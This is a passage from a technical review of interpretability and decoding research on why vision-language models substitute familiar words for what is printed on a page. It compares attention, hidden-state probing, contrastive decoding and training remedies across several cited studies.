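Attention also does not predict restoration in FaithC4. The group of scrambled words with 19 restorations received slightly less attention than the two groups with none (0.00009 against 0.00012). The model never restored random strings, even though they received less attention than scrambled words at every layer measured.

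*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) found almost no correlation between the spatial pattern of attention and correct answers in three VLMs. A classifier given 11 features of the attention pattern predicted correctness only 52% to 55% of the time, although a more elaborate classifier did better in a separate test. The paper also found that attention was causally necessary for the models to answer. Attention can therefore be needed to read an image without showing whether the model has read it correctly.

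*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that deep layers often attend to the relevant region even when the answer is wrong. It draws the more optimistic conclusion that the model perceived the evidence but failed to use it. But a model could also attend to the right region and misread what is there.

Veikherman and colleagues tested how well attention weights could identify an object's region and, separately, its colour, material or shape. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Attention scored 1.00 for the region in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only 0.69 to 0.83 for the attributes. A method that examined the content of the visual tokens scored 0.87 to 0.97 for the attributes. Attention to a scrambled word is therefore good evidence that the model found the word, but weaker evidence that it identified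 the letters.

### Reading the answer from hidden states

The better method uses the logit lens. Researchers take a hidden state from a middle layer and pass it through the step that normally converts the last layer's state into token scores, which gives a ranking of the vocabulary at that middle layer.

Veikherman and colleagues applied the logit lens to the visual tokens covering an object and measured how many competing attributes ranked below the correct one. They used a small classifier to combine the scores from all layers and predict whether the correct attribute was present. In both models, the visual tokens come before the question and can attend only to earlier positions, so the wording of the question could not influence them.

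Among questions that the models answered wrongly, the researchers detected both the object and its correct attribute in 84.4% of cases for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. To allow for mistakes by the classifier, they calculated a lower bound:

share of errors with the evidence present ≥ 1 − P(not detected) / P(not detected after adding noise)

Both probabilities are measured on the same errors. The bound assumes that the classifier finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is absent as when noise has obscured the object. For LLaVA, the classifier found nothing in 15.6% of the errors, and the reported bound is that the evidence was present in at least 77.5% of them. These figures imply that the classifier found nothing in about 69% of the errors after noise was added. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

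These figures show that the correct attribute is often detectable, but not that the image supports it more strongly than the wrong answer, because the classifier doesn't compare the two. If "green" ranks first and "red" second in the visual tokens for a red traffic light, "red" could still count as present. Some of the supposed utilisation failures may therefore be image-driven errors.

Detecting the evidence shows only a correlation, so Veikherman and colleagues also intervened by increasing attention to the object's region in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where they had detected the evidence and 12% of the others, so the detected evidence was related to something the model could use.

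Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, looked for the correct answer in the hidden states of ten VLMs, using images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They compared cases where a model's final scores favoured the colour shown with cases where the scores favoured the usual colour. The hidden states for the altered and ordinary images differed by about as much in both groups, with ratios from 0.81 to 1.20. Linear classifiers also recovered the colour from the hidden states with nearly equal confidence in both groups.

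This is good correlational evidence for prior override, because the colour was as easy to recover when the model got it wrong as when it got it right. However, the researchers trained the classifiers to find the colour, and the classifiers may have used information that the model itself does not. An all-blue banana is also much easier to detect than a changed letter in a small printed word.

The study then used activation patching to test causation. While a model processed the blue banana, the researchers replaced its hidden states at one layer with those from a yellow banana. Across the nine models tested, this switched 60% to 84% of the answers from the colour in the image to the object's usual colour. Replacing only the state at the last position switched at most 1%, so the answer depended on information spread across the other positions, mostly the image positions.

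No answer switched from the usual colour to the image's colour. The inserted states came from an image of a yellow banana, so they could hardly have made "blue" more likely. The patching therefore shows that visual information at this layer affects the answer, but not that "blue" was available when the model said "yellow".

Studies also differ on which answer leads first inside the model. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the image's answer typically overtakes the usual one 36% to 71% of the way through the network. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports the opposite order, with the answer from prior knowledge overtaking the image's answer. An early lead therefore does not reliably predict the final answer.

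### Feed-forward blocks that favour the wrong answer

Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, tried to find where the language prior enters the model. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 50 yes/no questions about objects in photographs, taken from the hardest part of POPE. With the logit lens, they calculated how much each layer's attention and feed-forward block changed the scores of the correct and incorrect answers:

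contribution = change in logit(correct answer) − change in logit(incorrect answer)

A positive value means the component pushed the model towards the correct answer. The table gives totals over the layers, averaged over the questions. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Model's answer | Attention, all layers | Feed-forward, all layers | Feed-forward, layers 16–22 | Feed-forward, other layers (calculated) |
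|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (40 questions) | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 | −6.7 |
| Wrong (10 questions) | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 | +1.5 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that attention gathers visual evidence, while the feed-forward blocks in layers 16 to 22 introduce language priors that can override it. They also found that when the model answered wrongly, the correct answer's probability started high and fell in the later layers.

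Ten wrong answers are weak evidence for that conclusion. Grouping the questions by outcome also makes part of the result unavoidable. The contributions roughly add up to the model's final preference, so when the answer is wrong, some component must have contributed toward it. The new finding is that the feed-forward blocks did so and attention on average did not.

The measurement doesn't show that this push came from language. Feed-forward blocks also transform visual information that attention has already brought to their position, so they could be processing a misleading visual signal. Repeating the measurement without the image would help to distinguish these explanations, but Guo and colleagues didn't do this. When the model answered correctly, the same blocks pushed towards the right answer far more strongly than attention did, and the prior probably doesn't explain all of that. The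 blocks outside layers 16 to 22 instead pushed towards the wrong answer when the model was correct and towards the correct one when it was wrong.

Weakening the feed-forward blocks tests their causal role, and the effects were small. When Guo and colleagues cut the output of layer 18's block by 60%, LLaVA's accuracy on the hardest POPE questions went from 85.1% to 85.2% on one collection of photographs, from 80.4% to 79.5% on another and from 81.5% to 81.1% on a third.

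With settings chosen for captions, the share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%. It fell from 57.4% to 55.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, stayed at 36.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and rose from 29.2% to 31.0% for InternVL3-8B. These blocks evidently influence some answers, but the results don't show that they are the main source of hallucinations.

### Signs that an answer owes little to the image

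*Mirage Probes* examines whether a model's internal state shows that it is answering as it would without an image. The study labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was missing, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, responded that it could not answer or was uncertain.

To reduce the influence of the wording, the researchers paired oppositely labeled paraphrases of one question about the same image. They then trained linear classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal state with the image present. Across three benchmarks, the classifiers were right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 65% and 52% of the time, respectively, so the internal states added some information. The study found no such signal in the vision encoder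 or the connector.

Classifiers that used the difference between the states with and without the image did much better, at 92% and 77%. The labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, which makes this result less surprising.

*Mirage Probes* proposes two kinds of mirage. In textual bias, the model answers from the text without using visual information. With a spurious image, the model constructs false visual content internally and answers as if that content came from an actual image. If spurious images occur in transcription, a hidden state that seems to contain visual evidence for "Uruguay" would not prove that the evidence came from the page.

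The argument for spurious images relies mainly on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. Compared with a generic prompt, the VQA-RAD questions lowered Ovis's log-probability of the correct answer by 0.41 on average, while questions from the general benchmark MMMU-Pro raised it by 1.20. The study infers that the text of the VQA-RAD questions couldn't have supplied the answers. But a mirage can be wrong, and the text may favour a wrong answer just as it favours "Uruguay", so a drop in the correct answer's probability doesn't rule out a language prior. The study calls the two-part distinction a hypothesis and its main evidence correlational.

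### Interventions on the path from image to answer

Vankadaru and DuTell provide stronger causal evidence, using their images that defy expectation. They ran each of eleven models on the original image and on a greyscale copy. They then inserted the internal values from the greyscale run into the original run, at either the image positions or the answer position, one group of layers at a time.

In the first layers, changing the image positions reproduced the full effect of converting the image to greyscale, and changing the answer position had no effect. In the late layers, the answer position mattered more. The crossover occurred 53% to 74% of the way through the network. Its depth is informative, but some crossover was inevitable because the image positions in the first layer determine everything the image contributes later, and the answer position in the last layer determines the output.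 The depth was about the same when the image agreed with the model's expectation, so prior override seems to use the ordinary route for reading images.

Next they selected the 20 attention heads that pushed most strongly towards the image's answer. In seven of eight architectures, replacing those heads' outputs with their averages reversed 4% to 25% of the decisions that had followed the image, compared with at most 6.5% for random heads in the same layers. The selected heads therefore help bring the visual evidence into the answer.

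The reverse intervention tests whether the correct answer is present inside the model when its output follows the prior. Vankadaru and DuTell tripled each selected head's deviation from its average output. In nine models, this changed 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the prior into the answer supported by the image. It worked better than amplifying random heads in eight of the nine. Because amplification only strengthens a signal the heads already carry, many of these images must have left usable evidence inside the model, which supports prior override.

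The errors that remained are harder to interpret because the evidence for the correct reading may have been too weak or carried by other heads, or may never have formed. The intervention also worked less reliably on a second set of images, where the selected heads outperformed random ones in only five of the nine models.

Vankadaru and DuTell also predicted that sharpening the unexpected object, or raising its contrast, would make the models follow the image more often. The prediction failed in all nine models tested. They conclude that evidence from a clear object already reaches the answer, so improving the picture adds nothing. That is plausible for these images, but sharpening might also fail if the encoder represents even a clear object badly.

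### From objects to printed words

Most of these experiments concern objects or colours, which a model can often name in one token. To read a printed word, it must identify several small shapes in order. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) studied how text from an image reaches the language model in five VLMs, including members of the Qwen3-VL family. It found a range of layers in which that text begins to affect the output. The depth of this range depends on how the architecture combines vision and language.

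*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that transcription in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL depends causally on a small set of attention heads. These overlap with the heads that retrieve and copy ordinary text, and specialised OCR training mostly changed the strength of their effects rather than which heads were involved. Given this overlap, a word from elsewhere on the page could reach the output through the same heads as the correct word. That could explain answers such as "innovation" for "Leonardo", although neither study tested it.

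*Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* is more closely related to substitutions. It examines the internal states of PARSeq, a specialised recogniser with a decoder that writes text step by step. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell whether an image contained an especially rare sequence of letters. The classifiers' score rose from 0.60 to 0.70 through the encoder and then jumped in the decoder, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the language prior acts there.

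This result is correlational, and the classifiers detected rarity, not the letters. An encoder could represent every letter of "VEICHLES" correctly without encoding that the sequence is rare, or it could misread two letters and output something closer to "VEHICLES". To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to recover the order of the letters from the encoder's output. On damaged documents, where DocHallu's patching traced errors to the encoder, that output may not contain the correct letters.

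## Whether stronger reliance on the image corrects the errors

Remedies that strengthen the image's influence on the language model also test what causes the errors. They should correct some of the wrong words if the correct letters reach the language model but it makes too little use of them. Errors driven by the image should persist or become more likely.

Methods that act only while the model generates text can amplify an existing signal from the image but can't create one. Training could in principle teach a model to use an image it had been ignoring.

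### What contrastive decoding adds to a word's score

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) and multi-modal mutual-information decoding (M3ID) both run the model twice for each token. VCD's second run uses a noised copy of the image, and M3ID's uses no image. Writing ℓ(x) for the logit of a token x, the two methods choose tokens by these scores:

VCD score(x) = (1 + α) · ℓ(x | image) − α · ℓ(x | noised image)

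M3ID score(x) = (1 + w) · ℓ(x | image) − w · ℓ(x | no image)

Karamolegkou and colleagues set the weight w at token t to the smaller of 0.5 and e^(0.02t) − 1, so it starts near zero and reaches 0.5 at the 21st token. For VCD, they used α = 1 and a plausibility constraint that discards any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability.

A logit differs from a log-probability only by a constant that is the same for every token. The M3ID score can therefore be rewritten as

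M3ID score(x) = log p(x | image) + w · gain(x) + constant

M3ID thus adds a multiple of image gain to every candidate's score, whether the candidate is right or wrong. For a wrong word against the right one, each a single token, the result is

new log-odds = (1 + w) × (image's push) + (prior's push)

The image's push toward the wrong word is that word's gain minus the right word's gain. The prior's push is the log-odds of the wrong word over the right one without the image. At full strength, M3ID multiplies the image's push by 1.5 and leaves the prior's push unchanged. The table shows the effect on three hypothetical errors.

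| Error | Text alone, wrong : right | Image's effect on the odds | Ordinary decoding | M3ID at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image ignored | 30 : 1 | None | 30 : 1 | 30 : 1 |
| Prior override | 100 : 1 | 60 : 1 for the right word | 1.7 : 1 | 1 : 4.6 |
| Image-driven error | 1 : 10 | 30 : 1 for the wrong word | 3 : 1 | 16 : 1 |

M3ID corrects the prior override, strengthens the image-driven error and has no effect where the model ignored the image. But it can't correct every override. When the image favours the right word 60 to 1, M3ID succeeds only if the text alone favours the wrong word by less than about 465 to 1.

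*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for contrastive decoding in general. When a correct token competes with a wrong one, the method helps the token whose logit falls further in the second run, even if that is the wrong token.

### Trials on Greek and Arabic pages

Karamolegkou and colleagues tested both methods on the three VLMs for which they had measured image gain. The table gives the change in median CER, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements. An asterisk marks changes with an unadjusted p-value below .05.

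| Model | M3ID, Greek | M3ID, Arabic | VCD, Greek | VCD, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −1.06* | +7.76* | +0.25 | −2.95* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.73* | +2.91* | +0.13 | −0.50* |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +2.30 | Run incomplete | +1.31* | +0.55 |

M3ID helped the Qwen models in Greek and harmed them in Arabic, while VCD helped them only in Arabic. Neither method significantly helped olmOCR in either language, and with VCD it did worse on 79 of the 90 Greek pages.

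M3ID improved 59 of Qwen3-VL-8B's Greek pages and harmed 30, while it improved 33 of olmOCR's and harmed 51. These results contradict a simple prediction from image gain. Low gain suggests that a wrong word came from the language prior, so olmOCR, whose whole-word errors in Greek had the lowest gain, should have benefited most. Qwen3-VL-8B's errors depended on the image, so it should have benefited least or got worse.

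The comparison between languages also goes against the prediction. In Arabic, the Qwen models' correct tokens had higher median gains than their lexical errors, while in Greek the correct tokens had lower median gains. A method that rewards gain should therefore have worked better in Arabic than in Greek, but it did not.

The prediction could fail because, under the formula, M3ID's effect depends on the wrong word's gain relative to the right word's at the same position, and the study measured gain only for the tokens the model wrote. Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words may have gained a lot from the image while the right words gained more, in which case the errors would be prior overrides that M3ID can correct. olmOCR's wrong words gained little, but if the right words also gained little, M3ID had almost nothing to amplify.

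CER is also a poor measure of whole-word substitutions. Accents and other diacritics made up 41.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on the Greek pages, and whole-word substitutions only 4.1%, so M3ID could have produced its entire improvement by correcting accents. Sorting the errors in the new transcriptions by type would show whether it did.

The decoding settings make the comparison between models less reliable. In the M3ID runs, Karamolegkou and colleagues forbade the model to write the same sequence of three tokens twice. They applied the same rule to the baseline, so each comparison is fair, but the rule can cause errors. The Greek pages average about 190 words, and these models split Greek into short tokens, so a faithful transcription would often have to repeat a sequence. Part of M3ID's improvement in Greek may come from fewer errors caused by this rule. The olmOCR runs also penalized every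 token already used, while the Qwen runs did not.

The Arabic test used single lines, which may also matter. M3ID reaches full strength early on a Greek page, but an Arabic line of about ten words may be partly finished by then. At the start of a line, the run without the image has almost no text to work from, so it poorly estimates which words the sentence makes likely. VCD's noised image may still show that the text is Arabic and roughly where the words are, which could explain why VCD did better on Arabic. Running M3ID on whole Arabic pages, with the same settings as in Greek, would test this.

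### Whether the contrast produces the gains

Several papers argue that the published gains from contrastive decoding on photographs come from side effects. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) tested the plausibility constraint alone, without subtracting a second run. When the model sampled its answers, the constraint improved results on the object questions in POPE by about 2.5%, about as much as the full contrastive methods did. The constraint removes unlikely tokens, so sampling behaves more like greedy decoding.

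*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for longer outputs. It also reports that the shift the contrast produces gives no information about whether a question involves a hallucination, and recommends comparing contrastive decoding methods with greedy decoding before accepting their gains.

The Greek and Arabic trials already meet that standard, because Karamolegkou and colleagues used greedy baselines. The most probable token always passes the plausibility constraint, so the constraint alone would not have changed the output. VCD's improvement in Arabic must therefore come from the contrast, but this doesn't show that the contrast corrected whole words.

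A tendency to answer "yes" can also inflate scores on photographs. In a test by Chen and colleagues, VCD raised the share of present objects a model recognised from 74.4% to 76.6%, but it also raised false reports of absent objects from 8.1% to 10.4%, so overall accuracy stayed at 83.1%. The criticism doesn't apply equally to every method. AvisC, a contrastive method that alters the visual tokens instead of the picture, raised recognition of present objects to 76.0% and lowered false reports to 7.0%.

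In captions, a method can change the number of hallucinations without affecting the model's choice between a right and a wrong object. All five methods that Chen and colleagues tested made captions more descriptive. To test whether descriptiveness affects hallucination, they had a model continue captions from two openings that mentioned the same objects, one plain and one with more adjectives. After the plain opening, 20.0% of continuations mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 31.7% after the descriptive one.

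Their benchmark avoids this problem by comparing the scores of present and absent objects at a single point in the output, before any filtering. It uses 2,000 photographs with five candidate objects each. Some methods consistently favoured the objects that were present, while others made large corrections but also introduced more errors. This helps explain why a stronger contrast improved some methods and made others worse, as the condition on the two logits implies. VCD's failures on colours and materials fit the same pattern.

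### Remedies that do not strengthen the image

Karamolegkou and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-8B correct every system's transcriptions from the text alone, without the page. In Greek, this significantly improved the transcriptions of four of the seven systems. Tesseract's improved most, with median CER falling by 0.90 points, while Qwen3-VL-8B's corrections to its own output made almost no difference (−0.02).

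Such a correction can be right without being based on the image. A language model can correct προσδολὴν to προσβολὴν because only the second is a word. But nothing in the text would lead it to change "Uruguay" to "Paraguay" in a sentence that suits both, and it may wrongly correct a misspelling that really is on the page. The improvement shows that some errors can be repaired from the text alone, but it doesn't show what caused them.

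In Arabic, the same procedure significantly worsened the output of six of the seven systems. Kraken, the most accurate system, had the largest decline. Its median CER rose by 4.5 points from 3.1%, and 2,298 of its 3,197 lines got worse. When a transcription is already accurate, a corrector has few errors to fix and is able to introduce many new ones.

Script masking, another remedy they tried, prevents the model from writing any token with characters outside the page's main script, apart from permitted punctuation and spaces. It can block ΠάULO, but it doesn't change how the model chooses between two Greek words, so it provides little evidence about whether that choice depends on the image or the prior. Cross-script errors were also at most 3.5% of any VLM's Greek errors, so a mask could correct few of them.

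The mask nevertheless raised median CER in Greek by 12.0 to 74.7 points. In Arabic, it changed CER by less than 0.2 points for four of the VLMs but raised DeepSeek-OCR's by 79.2. Karamolegkou and colleagues attribute part of the increase in Greek to the few tokens that remain available. DeepSeek-OCR doesn't fit that explanation, because it kept far more tokens in Arabic (3,426) than in Greek (862), where the mask harmed it least.

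### Redirecting attention and changing the prompt

Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, tried to make models read familiar text instead of reciting it. Their dataset, GlitchText, contains well-known Chinese and English passages with deliberate errors, printed on a plain background. A model that has memorised a passage has an unusually strong prior for the original word.

They found that models relied less on the image as the transcription grew longer, although a memorised passage also becomes more predictable as the model writes more of it.

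Their remedy has two parts and needs no training. The first adds structured noise to the model's position embeddings, the signals that mark each token's place in the sequence. The second detects overconfident predictions that seem to come from the prior and shifts attention to important regions of the image. Together they reduced CER by 12% and helped most on long texts.

The improvement suggests that the models had visual evidence they weren't fully using, as in prior override. But noise in the position signals might also help by disrupting recitation, without giving the image more influence, so the combined result doesn't show that stronger reliance on the image caused the improvement. Shu and colleagues also direct the model towards text in the image. Their method searches the image from coarse to fine for regions likely to contain text, then mixes in the output of a text-focused layer.

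A simpler remedy is to tell the model not to correct anything. Lee and colleagues added such a warning to their prompt for FaithC4, and it roughly halved the extra errors that scrambling caused in Qwen3-VL-4B. It also raised the error rate on clean pages, so the total WER on scrambled pages fell by only a quarter, from 2.33% to 1.73%. For Qwen3.5-4B, the total fell from 1.73% to 1.38%.

The warning's value depends on how many misspellings a collection contains. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it raised WER by 0.37 points on clean pages and lowered it by 0.60 points when 7.3% of the words were scrambled. If the effect changes linearly between those two levels, the warning helps only when more than about 2.8% of the words are misspelled, which is far more than in most printed documents.

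Lee and colleagues then repeated the trial with the models' reasoning mode on. The extra errors from scrambling changed little, rising from 1.07 to 1.21 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.04 to 1.07 for Qwen3.5-4B. They conclude that transcription works as direct perception in these models and that deliberation doesn't improve it.

However, Qwen3-VL-4B wrote no reasoning tokens and Qwen3.5-4B left its reasoning block empty, so the trial can't show whether reasoning helps. Qwen3-VL-4B's WER on clean pages still dropped from 0.66% back to 0.29%, so a change of settings alone moved the error rate by as much as the warning had. Cheng and colleagues' models did write out their reasoning. Of the three they compared with ordinary versions, two restored normal spellings more often than the ordinary versions did.

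### Training on tokens that depend on the image

Shen and colleagues tested the idea in training. They distinguish three types of tokens by how noise in the image changes their probability. Noise makes image-positive tokens much less likely, makes image-negative tokens much more likely, and barely affects image-invariant tokens. Most of the hallucinated objects were image-invariant, so giving more weight to image-positive tokens looked promising.

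They trained each model for two passes over its data and reweighted the tokens in the second. Each token's weight was proportional to e^(0.5d), where d is the token's dependence on the image. This ranges from 0 to 1, with negative values counted as 0. A fully dependent token counted about 1.65 times as much as one that did not depend on the image. The table compares this method with ordinary training. Recall is the percentage of objects in the photographs that the captions mention.

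| Model and training data | Captions with an absent object, ordinary | With extra weight | Recall, ordinary | With extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, detailed descriptions | 54.2% | 56.8% | 78.3% | 78.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, general instructions | 57.0% | 52.2% | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, detailed descriptions | 54.6% | 52.4% | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| PaliGemma-3B, detailed descriptions | 51.0% | 52.8% | 76.3% | 79.1% |
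| Bunny-8B, detailed descriptions | 44.4% | 44.0% | 74.4% | 75.9% |

Emphasising image-positive tokens increased recall in all five cases. The share of captions that mentioned an object absent from the image rose in two cases and fell in three, although Shen and colleagues conclude that this emphasis increases both recall and hallucination. Emphasising image-negative tokens reduced that share in all five cases, to between 40.4% and 51.2%, and reduced recall in four.

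Differences of a few points mean little here, because each result comes from a single training run. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues removed a random tenth of the general instructions and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in the ordinary way. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 57.0% to 52.8%, almost as much as with the extra weight. Removing a random fifth lowered it to 50.4%. The drop in the table's second row is therefore no evidence that the weighting helped, and the rises of 2.6 and 1.8 points are too small to show that it did harm.

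The rise in recall is more consistent. Image-positive tokens often name visible things, so training on them may teach a model to mention more objects, including some that aren't there. If the training captions contain hallucinations, weighting image-dependent words more heavily could also teach the model some of them.

VCD performed no better in the same study. In four of the five cases, it produced more captions that mentioned an absent object than ordinary training did, even at the best of three noise levels. Shen and colleagues suggest that VCD can't correct image-invariant tokens because the model gives them nearly the same score when the image is noised. That would explain the failures only if the noise also made little difference to the right word's score.

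A related training method seems to work better for transcription. *HisDoc-OCR* (2026), a system for historical Chinese documents, gives extra weight to characters where they first occur. The model can't have copied these from its earlier output, so it has to rely more on the page. The system outperformed general-purpose and specialised VLMs, but it also encodes the page layout in the text and trains the model's attention, so its overall score doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

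### Training for exact copying

In *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewarded correct transcription, which is different from rewarding dependence on the image. They used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models for 300 steps on a mixture of documents, 40% of which had altered words. A typical altered page had three or four words with one letter changed. On altered pages, half of the reward depended on copying the altered words exactly.

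The full method adds guidance from a second model, the teacher, which receives the correct text but not the page. The guidance weakens as the trained model improves. The first two result columns below come from GlitchText, and the last from CHAOS-Bench, a set of 500 academic pages with altered letters.

| Model | Training | Altered words copied | Original words restored | Altered words copied, CHAOS-Bench |
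|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | None | 76.5% | 14.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Reward only | 91.3% | 4.2% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Reward and teacher | 93.4% | 3.4% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | None | 83.9% | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Reward only | 88.3% | 4.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Reward and teacher | 92.2% | 3.6% | 56.4% |

These changes are much larger than those produced by any of the contrastive methods, and restorations on GlitchText fell by more than half in both models. The reward also can't encourage image-driven errors in the altered words, because a wrong word gets no reward for copying, however strongly it depends on the image.

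The speed of the improvement suggests that the models could already see most of the altered letters. Qwen3.5-2B copied 7.2% of the altered words before training and 94.2% after 100 steps with the reward alone, on a separate set of 1,000 pages made in the same way as the training pages. Its average output for these words also grew from 1.2 tokens per word to 2.9. Common words often take a single token and misspelled ones several, so the untrained model had probably been writing ordinary words in place of the altered ones.

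Some of this improvement may be specific to the test. Wang and colleagues used the same table of letter substitutions for the training pages and the separate set, so the model could have learned which swaps to expect. After 300 training steps, it copied 98.1% of the altered words on those pages but only 51.5% on CHAOS-Bench.

The full method also improved Qwen3.5-2B's transcription of ordinary documents, though these made up 60% of the training data. Its score on OmniDocBench, a general test of document transcription, rose from 80.1 to 91.2. Wang and colleagues did not measure image gain, so the models may have learned to give more weight to the printed letters, less to the words predicted from context, or both.
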